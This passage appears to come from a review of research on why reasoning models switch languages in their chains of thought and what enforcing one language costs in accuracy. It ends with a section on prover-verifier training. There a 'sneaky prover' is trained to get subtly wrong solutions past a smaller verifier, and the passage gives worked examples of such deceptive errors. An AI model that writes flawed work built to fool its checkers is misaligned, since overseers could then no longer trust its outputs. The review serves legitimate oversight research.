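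Llama's Thai run also suggests that switching to English doesn't explain every gain. The model improved by 16.3 points while 84% of its words stayed Thai, almost as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English.

There is good evidence that the models in the runs that did collapse fell back on their English ability. Park and colleagues gave a larger, 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model each test problem in both Chinese and English. Before training on Chinese problems, it solved 46.4% in both languages and another 35.8% in English only. After training, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% in English only. It also solved the English versions of 95.7% of the problems it solved in Chinese. When asked in Chinese, it almost never answered in Chinese.

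Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages when it would otherwise have kept to one. After 2,000 steps of training on Korean GSM8K, Qwen scored 43.1% on that test, with 94.0% of its words in Korean, and 27.1% on MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition-style problems. When the training mix included harder problems, accuracy rose to 47.5% on GSM8K and 46.7% on MATH500, but the share of Korean words fell to 14.5% and 2.1%.

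Practice on harder problems helps in any language, so the 19.6-point gain on MATH500 can't be attributed to reasoning in English alone. Supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same problems raised MATH500 accuracy from 24.0% to 30.9% when the harder set was included, and 94.5% of the words stayed Korean. No run combined the harder problems with a language reward. Such a run would be more informative about large reasoning models than any run on GSM8K, because those models train mostly on hard problems.

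### What it cost to stay in Ukrainian

Park and colleagues tried several ways to stop Llama from switching to English. One used DeepSeek's reward with a weight of 0.5. Another added a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the answer had more than ten words. The length requirement kept the model from getting the bonus with a very short reply. A third left the reward unchanged but discarded answers that were mostly English and sampled again until the group was full.

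They also narrowed the sampling during training. Top-p sampling at 0.8 restricts each choice to the most likely words that together hold 80% of the probability, and a lower temperature makes likely words even more likely. Either change removes many of the rare English openings that start the switch. Finally, they trained on a mix of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems.

| Training run | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words on GSM8K | MATH500 accuracy |
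|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
| Accuracy reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 |
| Language reward, weight 0.5 | 62.5 | 81.6 | – |
| Fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 | – |
| Discarding mostly English answers | 63.8 | 88.0 | – |
| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 35.8 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 |
| Four-language mix | 63.5 | 79.6 | 33.2 |

The language reward lowered GSM8K accuracy by 8.4 points. By the break-even rule, total reward still rose clearly, because at a weight of 0.5 the 81-point rise in the share of Ukrainian words added about 0.41 and the lost accuracy subtracted only 0.08.

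All six methods brought the share of Ukrainian back to about where it had started, and each lowered accuracy by between 5.3 and 8.8 points. Discarding English answers lowered accuracy by 7.1 points even though it adds no competing term to the reward. Most of the loss must therefore come from reasoning in Ukrainian, and little from the language term diluting the training signal.

On MATH500 the losses were larger, from 10.2 points at the lower temperature to 14.4 with the four-language mix, and left the model close to its accuracy before training. Some of the loss was unrelated to the language the model reasoned in. Training on a mix of only Ukrainian and Korean cut MATH500 accuracy by 5.6 points, to 42.0%, although the model still reasoned in English. Narrower sampling also reduces the variety of solutions the model tries, which could lower accuracy in any language.

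The reward lowered accuracy much less where there was little language drift to prevent. Qwen trained on Korean GSM8K scored 31.5% on a Korean test of general knowledge without the language reward and 31.0% with it, while the share of Korean words rose from 71.6% to 75.2%. The test is multiple choice and the model did little better than guessing, so the test could hardly have shown a large loss in accuracy.

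### Rewarding English or the language of the question

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), mostly at Apple, ran a much broader comparison in *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on 62 kinds of automatically generated puzzles, from arithmetic to mazes and logic. Each run lasted 500 steps and used either one of 11 languages or all of them together. The training program made a puzzle harder whenever the model had succeeded in more than 70% of its recent attempts.

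For each language, they rewarded reasoning in English in one run and, where possible, reasoning in the language of the question ("native-language reasoning") in another. A correct answer earned 1, plus up to 0.5 for the right format and up to 0.5 for reasoning in the right language. A wrong answer earned no bonus, so the reward could not reinforce wrong answers for their language. A correct, well-formatted answer therefore earned 2 if the reasoning was in the rewarded language and 1.5 if it was in another. Switching to another language raised the expected reward only if it increased accuracy by more than a third, for example from 60% to above 80%. They also did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the language bonus kept its modest weight even when every answer was correct.

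Both rewards led the models to reason mostly in the intended language. When the researchers tested models in the single language they had been trained in, 90.7% of chains were in English under the English reward, and 94.9% were in the question's language under the native reward. English reasoning was more accurate by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model.

Those figures cover five of the nine models. The researchers trained native-language versions only where at least 2.5% of the original model's chains were already in that language. For most of the other models, only Chinese met this condition. The researchers also left out eight of the remaining 50 pairs of runs because one of the two models had not adopted its assigned language. English led by an average of 2.8 points without those pairs and 2.4 points with them.

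In some languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and gemma-3-1b-it kept reasoning in the question's language despite the English reward, and their accuracy stayed close to that of the native-reward runs. Where the same models did switch to English, they improved consistently. The reward evidently affected accuracy only by changing the language the models reasoned in.

The advantage of reasoning in English was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. On easy mathematics, gemma-3-1b-it did better with English reasoning by more than 10 points in several languages, including Spanish, a widely spoken language. Training with native-language reasoning made gemma-3-1b-it worse at easy mathematics in Swahili and gemma-3-4b-it worse in Bengali, whereas training with English reasoning improved both.

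Dobler and colleagues suggest that their gaps are smaller than earlier ones because their models practised native-language reasoning for longer. That is plausible, but their averages may also have narrowed the gaps by including problems that the weakest models can barely attempt. Even when reasoning in English, gemma-3-1b-it solved only 2.4% of the hard mathematics problems, so reasoning in another language could hardly lower its score. They also ran each configuration only once, and at least one side effect of training was larger than the effect they were measuring. Under the English reward, Qwen3-4B ended 15.7 points below its original score on hard mathematics in its training language.

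The study has no run with an accuracy reward alone. Its gap of 1.3 to 4.1 points is between runs under two different language constraints, whereas Park and colleagues measured their losses against unconstrained reasoning. The English-reward runs are a reasonable substitute for an unconstrained run if the latter would have drifted into English anyway, but the figures understate the accuracy lost to language consistency if some mixture of languages works better than pure English.

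### A penalty that accuracy cannot buy off

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, used a far stricter rule to train their M-Thinker models. A response scores −1 if a language detector finds any language other than the question's in the reasoning or the answer. A wrong response in the right language scores 0, so a correct response with a stray English sentence can score lower than a wrong one without it.

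A second reward is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 compares the intermediate results in the model's reasoning with those in a correct English solution by the same model being trained, and scores the overlap from 0 to 1. A correct answer can receive up to twice the reward if its steps match.

They ran the ablation on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which they trained in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They tested it on MMATH, a set of 374 competition problems in ten languages. The table gives averages over the five training languages.

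| Added to the accuracy reward | Consistent answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Comparison with English steps | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Language penalty | 99.2 | 31.7 |
| Both | 99.2 | 35.6 |

The penalty alone lowered accuracy by 18.3 points. Comparing reasoning steps with an English solution recovered 3.9 of those points, but barely helped a model that already reasoned in English. The gain also depended on a capable judge. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the share of answers both correct and consistent was 31.7%, the same as without the comparison.

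After a second round of training, Zhang and colleagues' small model gave correct and consistent answers to 42.5% of problems. One round of training on accuracy alone had already reached 50.0% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write that their method almost overcomes the trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but they base this on a comparison with the model before training, which solved 34.8% of problems in any language.

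Another experiment used a soft reward, which gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for language consistency. Switching to English therefore increases the expected reward if it raises accuracy by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 points. The small model was about 18 points more accurate in English, and training it with the soft reward produced no consistent answers in any training language. That run also scored 3.2 points below the run without a language reward, which produced no consistent answers either. Accuracy can evidently differ by about 3 points between runs without any gain in readability.

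In the 7-billion-parameter version, the soft reward kept four of the five languages at least 90% consistent, but Korean lost consistency entirely. Average accuracy fell by 9.3 points, less than the break-even, as the rule would predict. The rule fits the individual languages less well. Japanese and Thai stayed consistent even though their accuracy ended 19.1 and 15.9 points below the accuracy-only run, so switching to English would have earned more reward. Training does not necessarily find the behavior that the rule identifies as earning the most reward.

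### Whose language the studies price

Most of these experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in a language in which it is weak. The results matter to a Ukrainian student who wants to follow the working, but they are much less relevant to a developer who wants to check reasoning in English. When Llama switched from Ukrainian to English, it became more accurate and, for an English reader, easier to read. For that reader, the 8.4 points are the accuracy lost by making the reasoning less readable. The English reward used by Dobler and colleagues also favors reasoning that an English reader can follow, and it produced the more accurate models.

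R1-Zero's mixing was a different case because its base model had learned mainly from Chinese and English and was strong in both. The closest evidence comes from two experiments that started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek trained it mainly on Chinese and English data and found no clear loss in mathematics from the language reward. Zhang and colleagues, using the strict penalty and the step comparison, measured a loss of 8.8 points after one round in their five training languages. Language is the most likely reason for the different results, but the experiments also differ in reward, data and benchmark.

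MMATH allows a closer comparison because it also includes English and Chinese, which were not training languages. The figures are for the accuracy-only run and for M-Thinker after one round.

| Model size | Question language | Accuracy only | M-Thinker | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | English | 55.4 | 55.0 | 99.6 → 98.4 |
| 1.5B | Chinese | 48.5 | 49.2 | 55.2 → 91.9 |
| 7B | English | 69.2 | 67.9 | 96.3 → 100.0 |
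| 7B | Chinese | 63.6 | 64.0 | 85.9 → 89.2 |

In the second row, the small model went from mixing languages in almost half its Chinese answers to about one in twelve, with no loss of accuracy. On the same test, the same method lowered its accuracy by 14.4 points in the training languages. The result is indirect, since this training included no Chinese questions and the step comparison may have offset some loss. Still, it suggests that a model strong in both languages loses very little accuracy by using only one.

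Language share also leaves out much of a mathematical chain of thought. Park and colleagues remove formulas before counting words, because they don't belong to any particular language. A page of unexplained equations joined by a dozen English words would therefore count as entirely consistent English.

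## Restricting the language of an already trained model

Training with a language reward produces a new model, so comparing it with the old one also measures whatever else the training changed. Researchers can instead prevent a trained model from using a certain language, which keeps the weights the same and changes only the permitted words. In one test, a model lost 5.6 points on competition mathematics when it had to reason only in Chinese, but the same restriction helped on another set of problems.

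### How a mask works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they again sum to one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the new probability of an allowed token z as

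q(z) = π(z) / α

Here π(z) is the token's original probability and α, the "feasible mass", is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model reasoning in Chinese is about to write that division by zero is undefined. It assigns 90% probability to the English word "undefined", 6% to a Chinese word that can also mean "meaningless", and 4% to one that can also mean "not yet defined". Masking English makes α 0.1 and raises the Chinese words to 60% and 40%. The model must then continue from a word it would rarely have produced. If the English word had started at 2%, α would be 0.98 and the mask would have little effect.

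Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, combined a mask with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The free and masked chains are therefore identical until the model would have written a forbidden token, so nearly all the difference in accuracy comes from answers that would have mixed languages.

### How often the models switch

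Before masking anything, Li and colleagues counted every switch between Chinese and English in answers to the Chinese and English versions of MATH500. Their program first removes formulas, variable names and function names such as "sin". The table covers the Chinese version. QwQ is Alibaba's series of reasoning models, built on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Answers with a switch (%) | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese (%) |
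|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction | 14.8 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on answers | 77.4 | 7.22 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on answers | 29.2 | 6.20 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on answers | 10.9 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
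| R1 | Reinforcement learning, mixed rewards | 27.1 | 4.39 | 0.38 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's examples | 21.2 | 1.94 | 0.24 |

On the English version, switching almost disappears. QwQ-32B-Preview switched in 0.6% of its answers, and R1-Zero and R1 never did.

Fine-tuning on text that people approve of seems to suppress language mixing, and reinforcement learning on final answers seems to bring it back. R1-Zero fits this pattern badly. It switched languages in fewer answers than R1, and far less often, which is the opposite of what DeepSeek's description suggests. Li and colleagues think greedy decoding may be the reason, since it never produces a switch that is only the second most likely continuation. But the last column shows that R1-Zero wrote twice as large a share of its tokens outside Chinese as R1 did, so it must have switched rarely and then stayed in English for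 longer. R1 was therefore more consistent by the measure DeepSeek rewarded, the share of words in the target language.

Li and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training and tested it on English problems. The share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed answers received average rewards 0.14 to 0.26 higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them, much as it reinforced English in the Ukrainian runs. At step 1,200, single-language answers had the higher average reward, 0.611 against 0.555. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each checkpoint was tested on 64 answers and that only nine were in a single language at step 1,200. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues call their claim that reinforcement learning promotes mixing preliminary.

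### Keeping QwQ in Chinese

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that mixed languages most. Without restrictions, it solved 90.6% of the Chinese MATH500 problems. When they masked English, accuracy fell by 5.6 points to 85.0% (paired t-test, p = 0.0017), and the number of errors rose by more than half. About 77% of the unrestricted answers contained a language switch, so the net loss among those answers was roughly 7 points.

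A developer who wants to read QwQ's mathematics in English can ask in English. Only about three answers in 500 to English prompts contained any Chinese, so masking it could lower accuracy by about 0.6 points at most. The model also scored 92.6% on the English version, 2 points more than on the Chinese one.

The result reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Free reasoning solved 87.7% in Chinese and 84.3% in English, and Chinese-only reasoning did better than free reasoning in Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that such problems appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, so the model handles them better in Chinese but still drifts into English. Each problem is worth 0.85 percentage points, so a few answers could decide the comparison. Still, without outside help, nearly pure English gave the best result on MATH500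 and pure Chinese gave the best result on Gaokao Cloze.

### Choosing which switches to allow

Banning English altogether removes beneficial switches along with harmful ones. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues intervened at single points in a reasoning chain. Where the model had switched languages, they blocked the switch and let the model finish. At some points where it could plausibly have continued in either language, they forced a switch. They labelled a switch beneficial if the model reached the correct answer only with it, harmful if it did so only without it, and neutral otherwise.

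Of the 2,670 labelled points on Gaokao Cloze, 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful. Changing a single word can alter the rest of a long chain of reasoning, so some answers would flip in each direction even if switching had no value. The evidence that switching helps is therefore the excess of beneficial points (382) over harmful ones (268), and many of these points come from the same problems.

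The language switches vary. Some save tokens, since "undefined" is one token in English and its Chinese equivalents take two. Others insert an English technical term, such as "Pythagorean identity", or a stock phrase, such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer". An English heading like "Final Answer" seems unlikely to improve reasoning that is already finished. QwQ sometimes changes language completely when it is stuck, though Li and colleagues note that it often still fails to solve the problem.

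Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a language switch will help. During decoding, the probe blocks switches it predicts will be harmful and forces ones it predicts will help. Averaged over five random splits of the data, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze (standard deviation 2.12).

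The 2.92-point gain on Gaokao Cloze is less convincing than the 1.62-point gain on MATH500. Each Gaokao test split has about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one problem per split. The researchers also scored the probe's decisions, with +1 for a helpful intervention, −1 for a damaging one and 0 for one that made no difference. The average on Gaokao Cloze was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average on MATH500 was 0.0056, with a standard deviation of 0.0029, so there is more reason to think the probe learned something there. Adding the 1.62 points to the free Chinese score gives about 92.2%, still slightly below the model's English score without a probe.

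### Masking a script

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, masked tokens by script rather than by language. English and French share many tokens, but the Latin, Han (Chinese) and Devanagari (Hindi) scripts do not overlap. The researchers applied the mask only to the chain of thought and left the final answer unrestricted. They tested three distilled versions of R1, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on puzzles in six languages about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

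On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did worst when they had to reason in the script of the question. Forcing them to reason in Latin script on Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models were about as accurate when restricted to the native script as when they reasoned freely, and less accurate when forced into the other major script.

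The French result is weak evidence about language mixing, because a model restricted to Latin script can still alternate between French and English. The Chinese result is relevant to mixing, and it conflicts with the 5.6-point loss for QwQ. One likely reason is that the distilled R1 models mix languages much less, so the mask had less to remove. Logic puzzles also need fewer technical terms than competition mathematics. However, Wang and colleagues analysed only chains that reached a final answer, so if the mask trapped a model in endless reasoning more often, their results would understate the harm.

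They also tried allowing Latin and Han together, which did no better than allowing only one of them. If alternating between English and Chinese were valuable in itself, this setting should have done better.

To look for a cause, they used the logit lens, a technique that shows which token the model would predict from each intermediate layer. On Hindi puzzles, the largest model's intermediate layers favoured Latin-script tokens, and Devanagari appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common both inside the network and in the written chain. The correlations for Hindi and Arabic were between 0.72 and 0.996, but they cover only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. Even so, the pattern fits a model that works largely in English internally and shows more of it on harder puzzles.

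### Asking for a language, and retraining lightly

A prompt constrains a model less than a mask does. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) first told six reasoning models which language to think in. The models often ignored the instruction on hard problems. When told to think in French, the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 nearly always thought in English. The researchers then began each chain of thought with a sentence in the desired language, such as the Spanish for "By request, I will start thinking in Spanish", and let the model continue.

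The table shows accuracy with the plain instruction and then with the added opening. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school problems from GSM8K, translated into other languages.

| Model | Chains in requested language, AIME (%) | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
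| R1-Distill 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Qi and colleagues write that the accuracy loss shrinks as models grow. On AIME, it shrinks as a share of the model's accuracy but not in points. The smallest model lost 2.1 points, or 44% of its accuracy, while the larger Skywork model lost 15.2 points, or 34%. The averages also cover every pairing of question language and thinking language, such as a Japanese question with reasoning in Swahili, so they don't measure how much accuracy a user would lose by asking for reasoning in the language of the question.

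The researchers next fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 on 100 or 250 worked solutions machine-translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. They tested each version on questions in 11 languages and prompted it to reason in the language it was fine-tuned on.

| Thinking language | Test | Chains in that language (%): before, 100, 250 examples | Accuracy (%): before, 100, 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
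| Japanese | AIME | 41.5, 76.4, 65.0 | 14.6, 4.9, 9.0 |
| Thai | AIME | 29.1, 99.6, 91.9 | 18.6, 4.6, 8.0 |
| Telugu | AIME | 15.8, 99.6, 100.0 | 24.3, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Thai | MGSM | 71.5, 97.6, 98.3 | 47.9, 36.7, 45.5 |
| Telugu | MGSM | 94.6, 99.6, 99.9 | 31.7, 5.5, 7.8 |

The fine-tuning itself must have damaged the model, because the change of language can't explain all of the lost accuracy. On MGSM the model already reasoned in Telugu 94.6% of the time, and training on 100 examples raised that by only 5 points, yet accuracy fell by 26.2 points. On GPQA the Telugu version scored 3.0%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the model must usually have failed to produce an answer in the required form. Training on a few hundred translated solutions can change the language of a model's chain of thought much faster than it can teach the model to reason in that language.

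### Variety of language during training

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, varied the language of sampled answers to improve training. In ordinary GRPO, the sampled answers to a question may all use similar reasoning. Their method, polyGRPO, samples five answers per question. The model chooses the language of one, and the prompt assigns each of the other four a language picked at random from ten. The reward depends on accuracy and format but not on language, so the languages that lead to correct answers become more likely.

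The closest comparison is a GRPO run where the model was given the same multilingual questions but answered only in English. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one commonsense reasoning benchmark.

| Model | Questions | Before training | GRPO, English answers | polyGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | English | 63.9 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All languages | 49.8 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
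| Llama3-8B-Instruct | English | 45.8 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | All languages | 32.1 | 36.8 | 38.5 |

For Qwen on English questions, a 6.5-point advantage on the commonsense test raises the average, while the advantage on each of the other benchmarks is 2 to 3.6 points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of varying the language from the effect of variety in general, which a developer might get by sampling English answers more randomly.

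The trained model ended up reasoning in English. In the first pass through the data, when free to choose its language, Qwen answered Thai training questions in Chinese 82% of the time. By the third pass, it answered 99.7% of them in English. Some foreign terms remained, but the model had gained from several languages in training without needing them afterwards. This is encouraging for readability because a developer could let a model explore in many languages and still end up with chains that an English reader can follow. But the language in polyGRPO varies mostly between whole answers, so its success is not evidence that switching languages within a chain helps.

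### A useful strategy or a habit

Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing is a deliberate strategy, citing the accuracy loss on MATH500, the gains from the probe, and the tendency of longer chains to mix more. *Logic-RL* (2025), an earlier study of logic puzzles, found higher accuracy in chains without mixing, but Li and colleagues object that it used a single dataset. However, their own result on Gaokao Cloze agrees with *Logic-RL*, and they describe QwQ's natural pattern of switching as suboptimal.

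Larger surveys give mixing only weak support. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed about 7,000 chains from 15 models, accounting for differences between models, languages and questions. How often a chain switched languages was not significantly related to accuracy. Switches that used words with the right meaning were associated with correct answers, while switches that merely read smoothly were associated with wrong ones. In a further set of more than 80,000 chains, dense switching was associated with wrong answers, and both English-dominated reasoning and a more even balance of languages were associated with correct ones. *x1* (2026), which compares a multilingual reasoning model with the model it was built from, reports a small association in favour of mixing. On MGSM, the net benefit was 0.26% where mixing had increased and 0.21% where it had decreased.

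Most of these results make sense if switching helps when the model moves to a language it handles better for that step. That would explain why English helped QwQ on MATH500 but hurt it on Gaokao problems, and why Hindi puzzles went better in Latin script. The switching looks largely like a habit that models formed where English usually helped and then applied everywhere. If so, masks behave much like language rewards, which lowered accuracy most in a model's weaker languages.

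### Why a mask probably overstates the cost

QwQ learned to solve problems while it was free to use English words in Chinese chains, and it had no practice in working without them. Reddy and colleagues show that the distortion from a mask accumulates. Each step adds log(1/α), where α is the probability that the unmasked model gives to the permitted tokens, and they call the total the "projection tax". QwQ's average Chinese answer contained 7.22 switches, counting both directions, so it moved into English about four times. If α were 0.1 each time, the masked model would be 10,000 times as likely as the unmasked model to write the resulting chain, and it would have to continue from text that it would almost never have produced without the mask.

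Much of the accuracy lost to a mask can come from this distortion rather than from the constraint making the task harder. Reddy and colleagues studied models that had to answer in strict formats such as JSON. When they let each model write a free draft first and then produce the answer under the same format constraint with the draft in view, average accuracy across six models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. This shows that a masked score can badly understate what a model can do, although the remedy wouldn't make reasoning readable, because the model would do its reasoning in the unconstrained draft.

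Training under the mask also helps. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt Llama models to a fixed output grammar. The adapted models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the original models under the same mask. The tasks were translation into sign-language notation, document classification and labelling names, so the figure doesn't transfer to mathematical reasoning, and some of the gain may come from practice at the tasks. The mechanism should still transfer. A model trained under a Chinese-only rule can learn to prefer the Chinese term for "undefined", after which α is close to 1 and the rule rarely changes the model's choice of word. Dobler and colleagues found gaps of only 1.3 to 4.1 points between English and native-language reasoning after sustained training.

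A mask may also understate the loss of accuracy, because QwQ keeps whatever it learned by mixing languages during training, whereas a model constrained from the start would explore fewer kinds of solution. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such variety can add 2 to 4 points on English questions, although they introduced it deliberately and compared it with English-only training. This could offset part of the overstatement, but 5.6 points still looks like a high estimate because it comes from the heaviest mixer that Li and colleagues tested. That model had no chance to adapt to the mask, and it solved the test problems slightly better in English.

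## Prover–verifier training and the legibility tax

A chain of thought can stay in one language and still be too confusing to check. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could judge. They found that people could judge the solutions too, but the model lost accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that model's score on grade-school mathematics as 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. In their own experiment, they avoided nearly all of this loss by having a second model rewrite finished solutions, but they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

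### Two provers and a small verifier

The method adapts a game designed for yes-or-no problems in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The prover always argues for "yes", whether or not that is true, and the verifier tries to give the right answer. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

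Anil and colleagues proved that the order of moves matters. The game leads to reliable proofs if the verifier chooses how to check proofs before it sees the problem, and the prover then adapts to that choice. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, since any information would help the verifier catch false claims. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a method, it can output the problem's answer and ignore the proof.

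Grade-school problems have many possible answers, so Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover two roles. The helpful prover has to get correct solutions accepted by the verifier, and the sneaky prover has to get wrong ones accepted. Both roles use the same network with different prompts, and the sneaky prover is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier is a separate network that reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct.

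Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z reaches the right answer to problem x and 0 if it does not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Completeness and soundness, the two conditions for checkability, can then be written as:

Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover h gives c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.

Soundness: for every problem x and every prover s of the same model class, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

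OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of the work, includes two sneaky solutions to a test problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The father is therefore 45. After one round of training, the prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and the father 75. A sound verifier has to reject both solutions, but it can find the error in the later one only by going back to the problem, because all the arithmetic is right.

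### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K and split the combined set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. The untrained prover generates these solutions in the first round. In later rounds, some of them come from the helpful and sneaky provers of earlier rounds.

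The prover then trains by reinforcement learning while the verifier stays fixed. For each problem, the prover gets the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The round usually ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those wrong solutions join the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Both networks return to their original weights before the next round, and only the verifier's data carry over.

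The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. The program takes the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracts the batch average from each, which gives V′. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one)
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role
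- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father. The scores below are invented, and their average is 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear derivation of 45 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fluent derivation of 75 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Muddled derivation of 45 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
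| Derivation with 5 × 9 = 36 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover earns less for a muddled derivation of the right answer than for a fluent derivation of a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward to put convincingness ahead of correctness. It could reduce accuracy, because a model that can solve a hard problem only in a confusing way gets no credit for solving it.

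Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first. A solution that fits the role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution earns −2. In the helpful role, the muddled derivation of 45 would then earn 0 and both wrong solutions would earn −2. Training went worse with this reward, even though it should favour accuracy. They suspect that the two roles soon adopted different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the role instead of the error. A small classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout this training, whereas with the preferred reward its accuracy was close to chance by the last round. They acknowledge they may not have found the best settings for the alternative reward, and they did not test its solutions on people.

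### What the equilibrium theorem proves

In an idealized form of the game, the verifier moves first, knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can in both roles. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier and the helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness exactly when they are part of an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its strategy. If some wrong solution could get a positive score, the sneaky prover would switch to it. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could raise its reward by solving it.

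The proof assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. But language models choose their words partly at random, and a given network can represent only some of the possible rules. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which a small network may be unable to do. Even if an equilibrium exists, training isn't guaranteed to find it. The theorem also assumes that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and the preferred reward violates this assumption.

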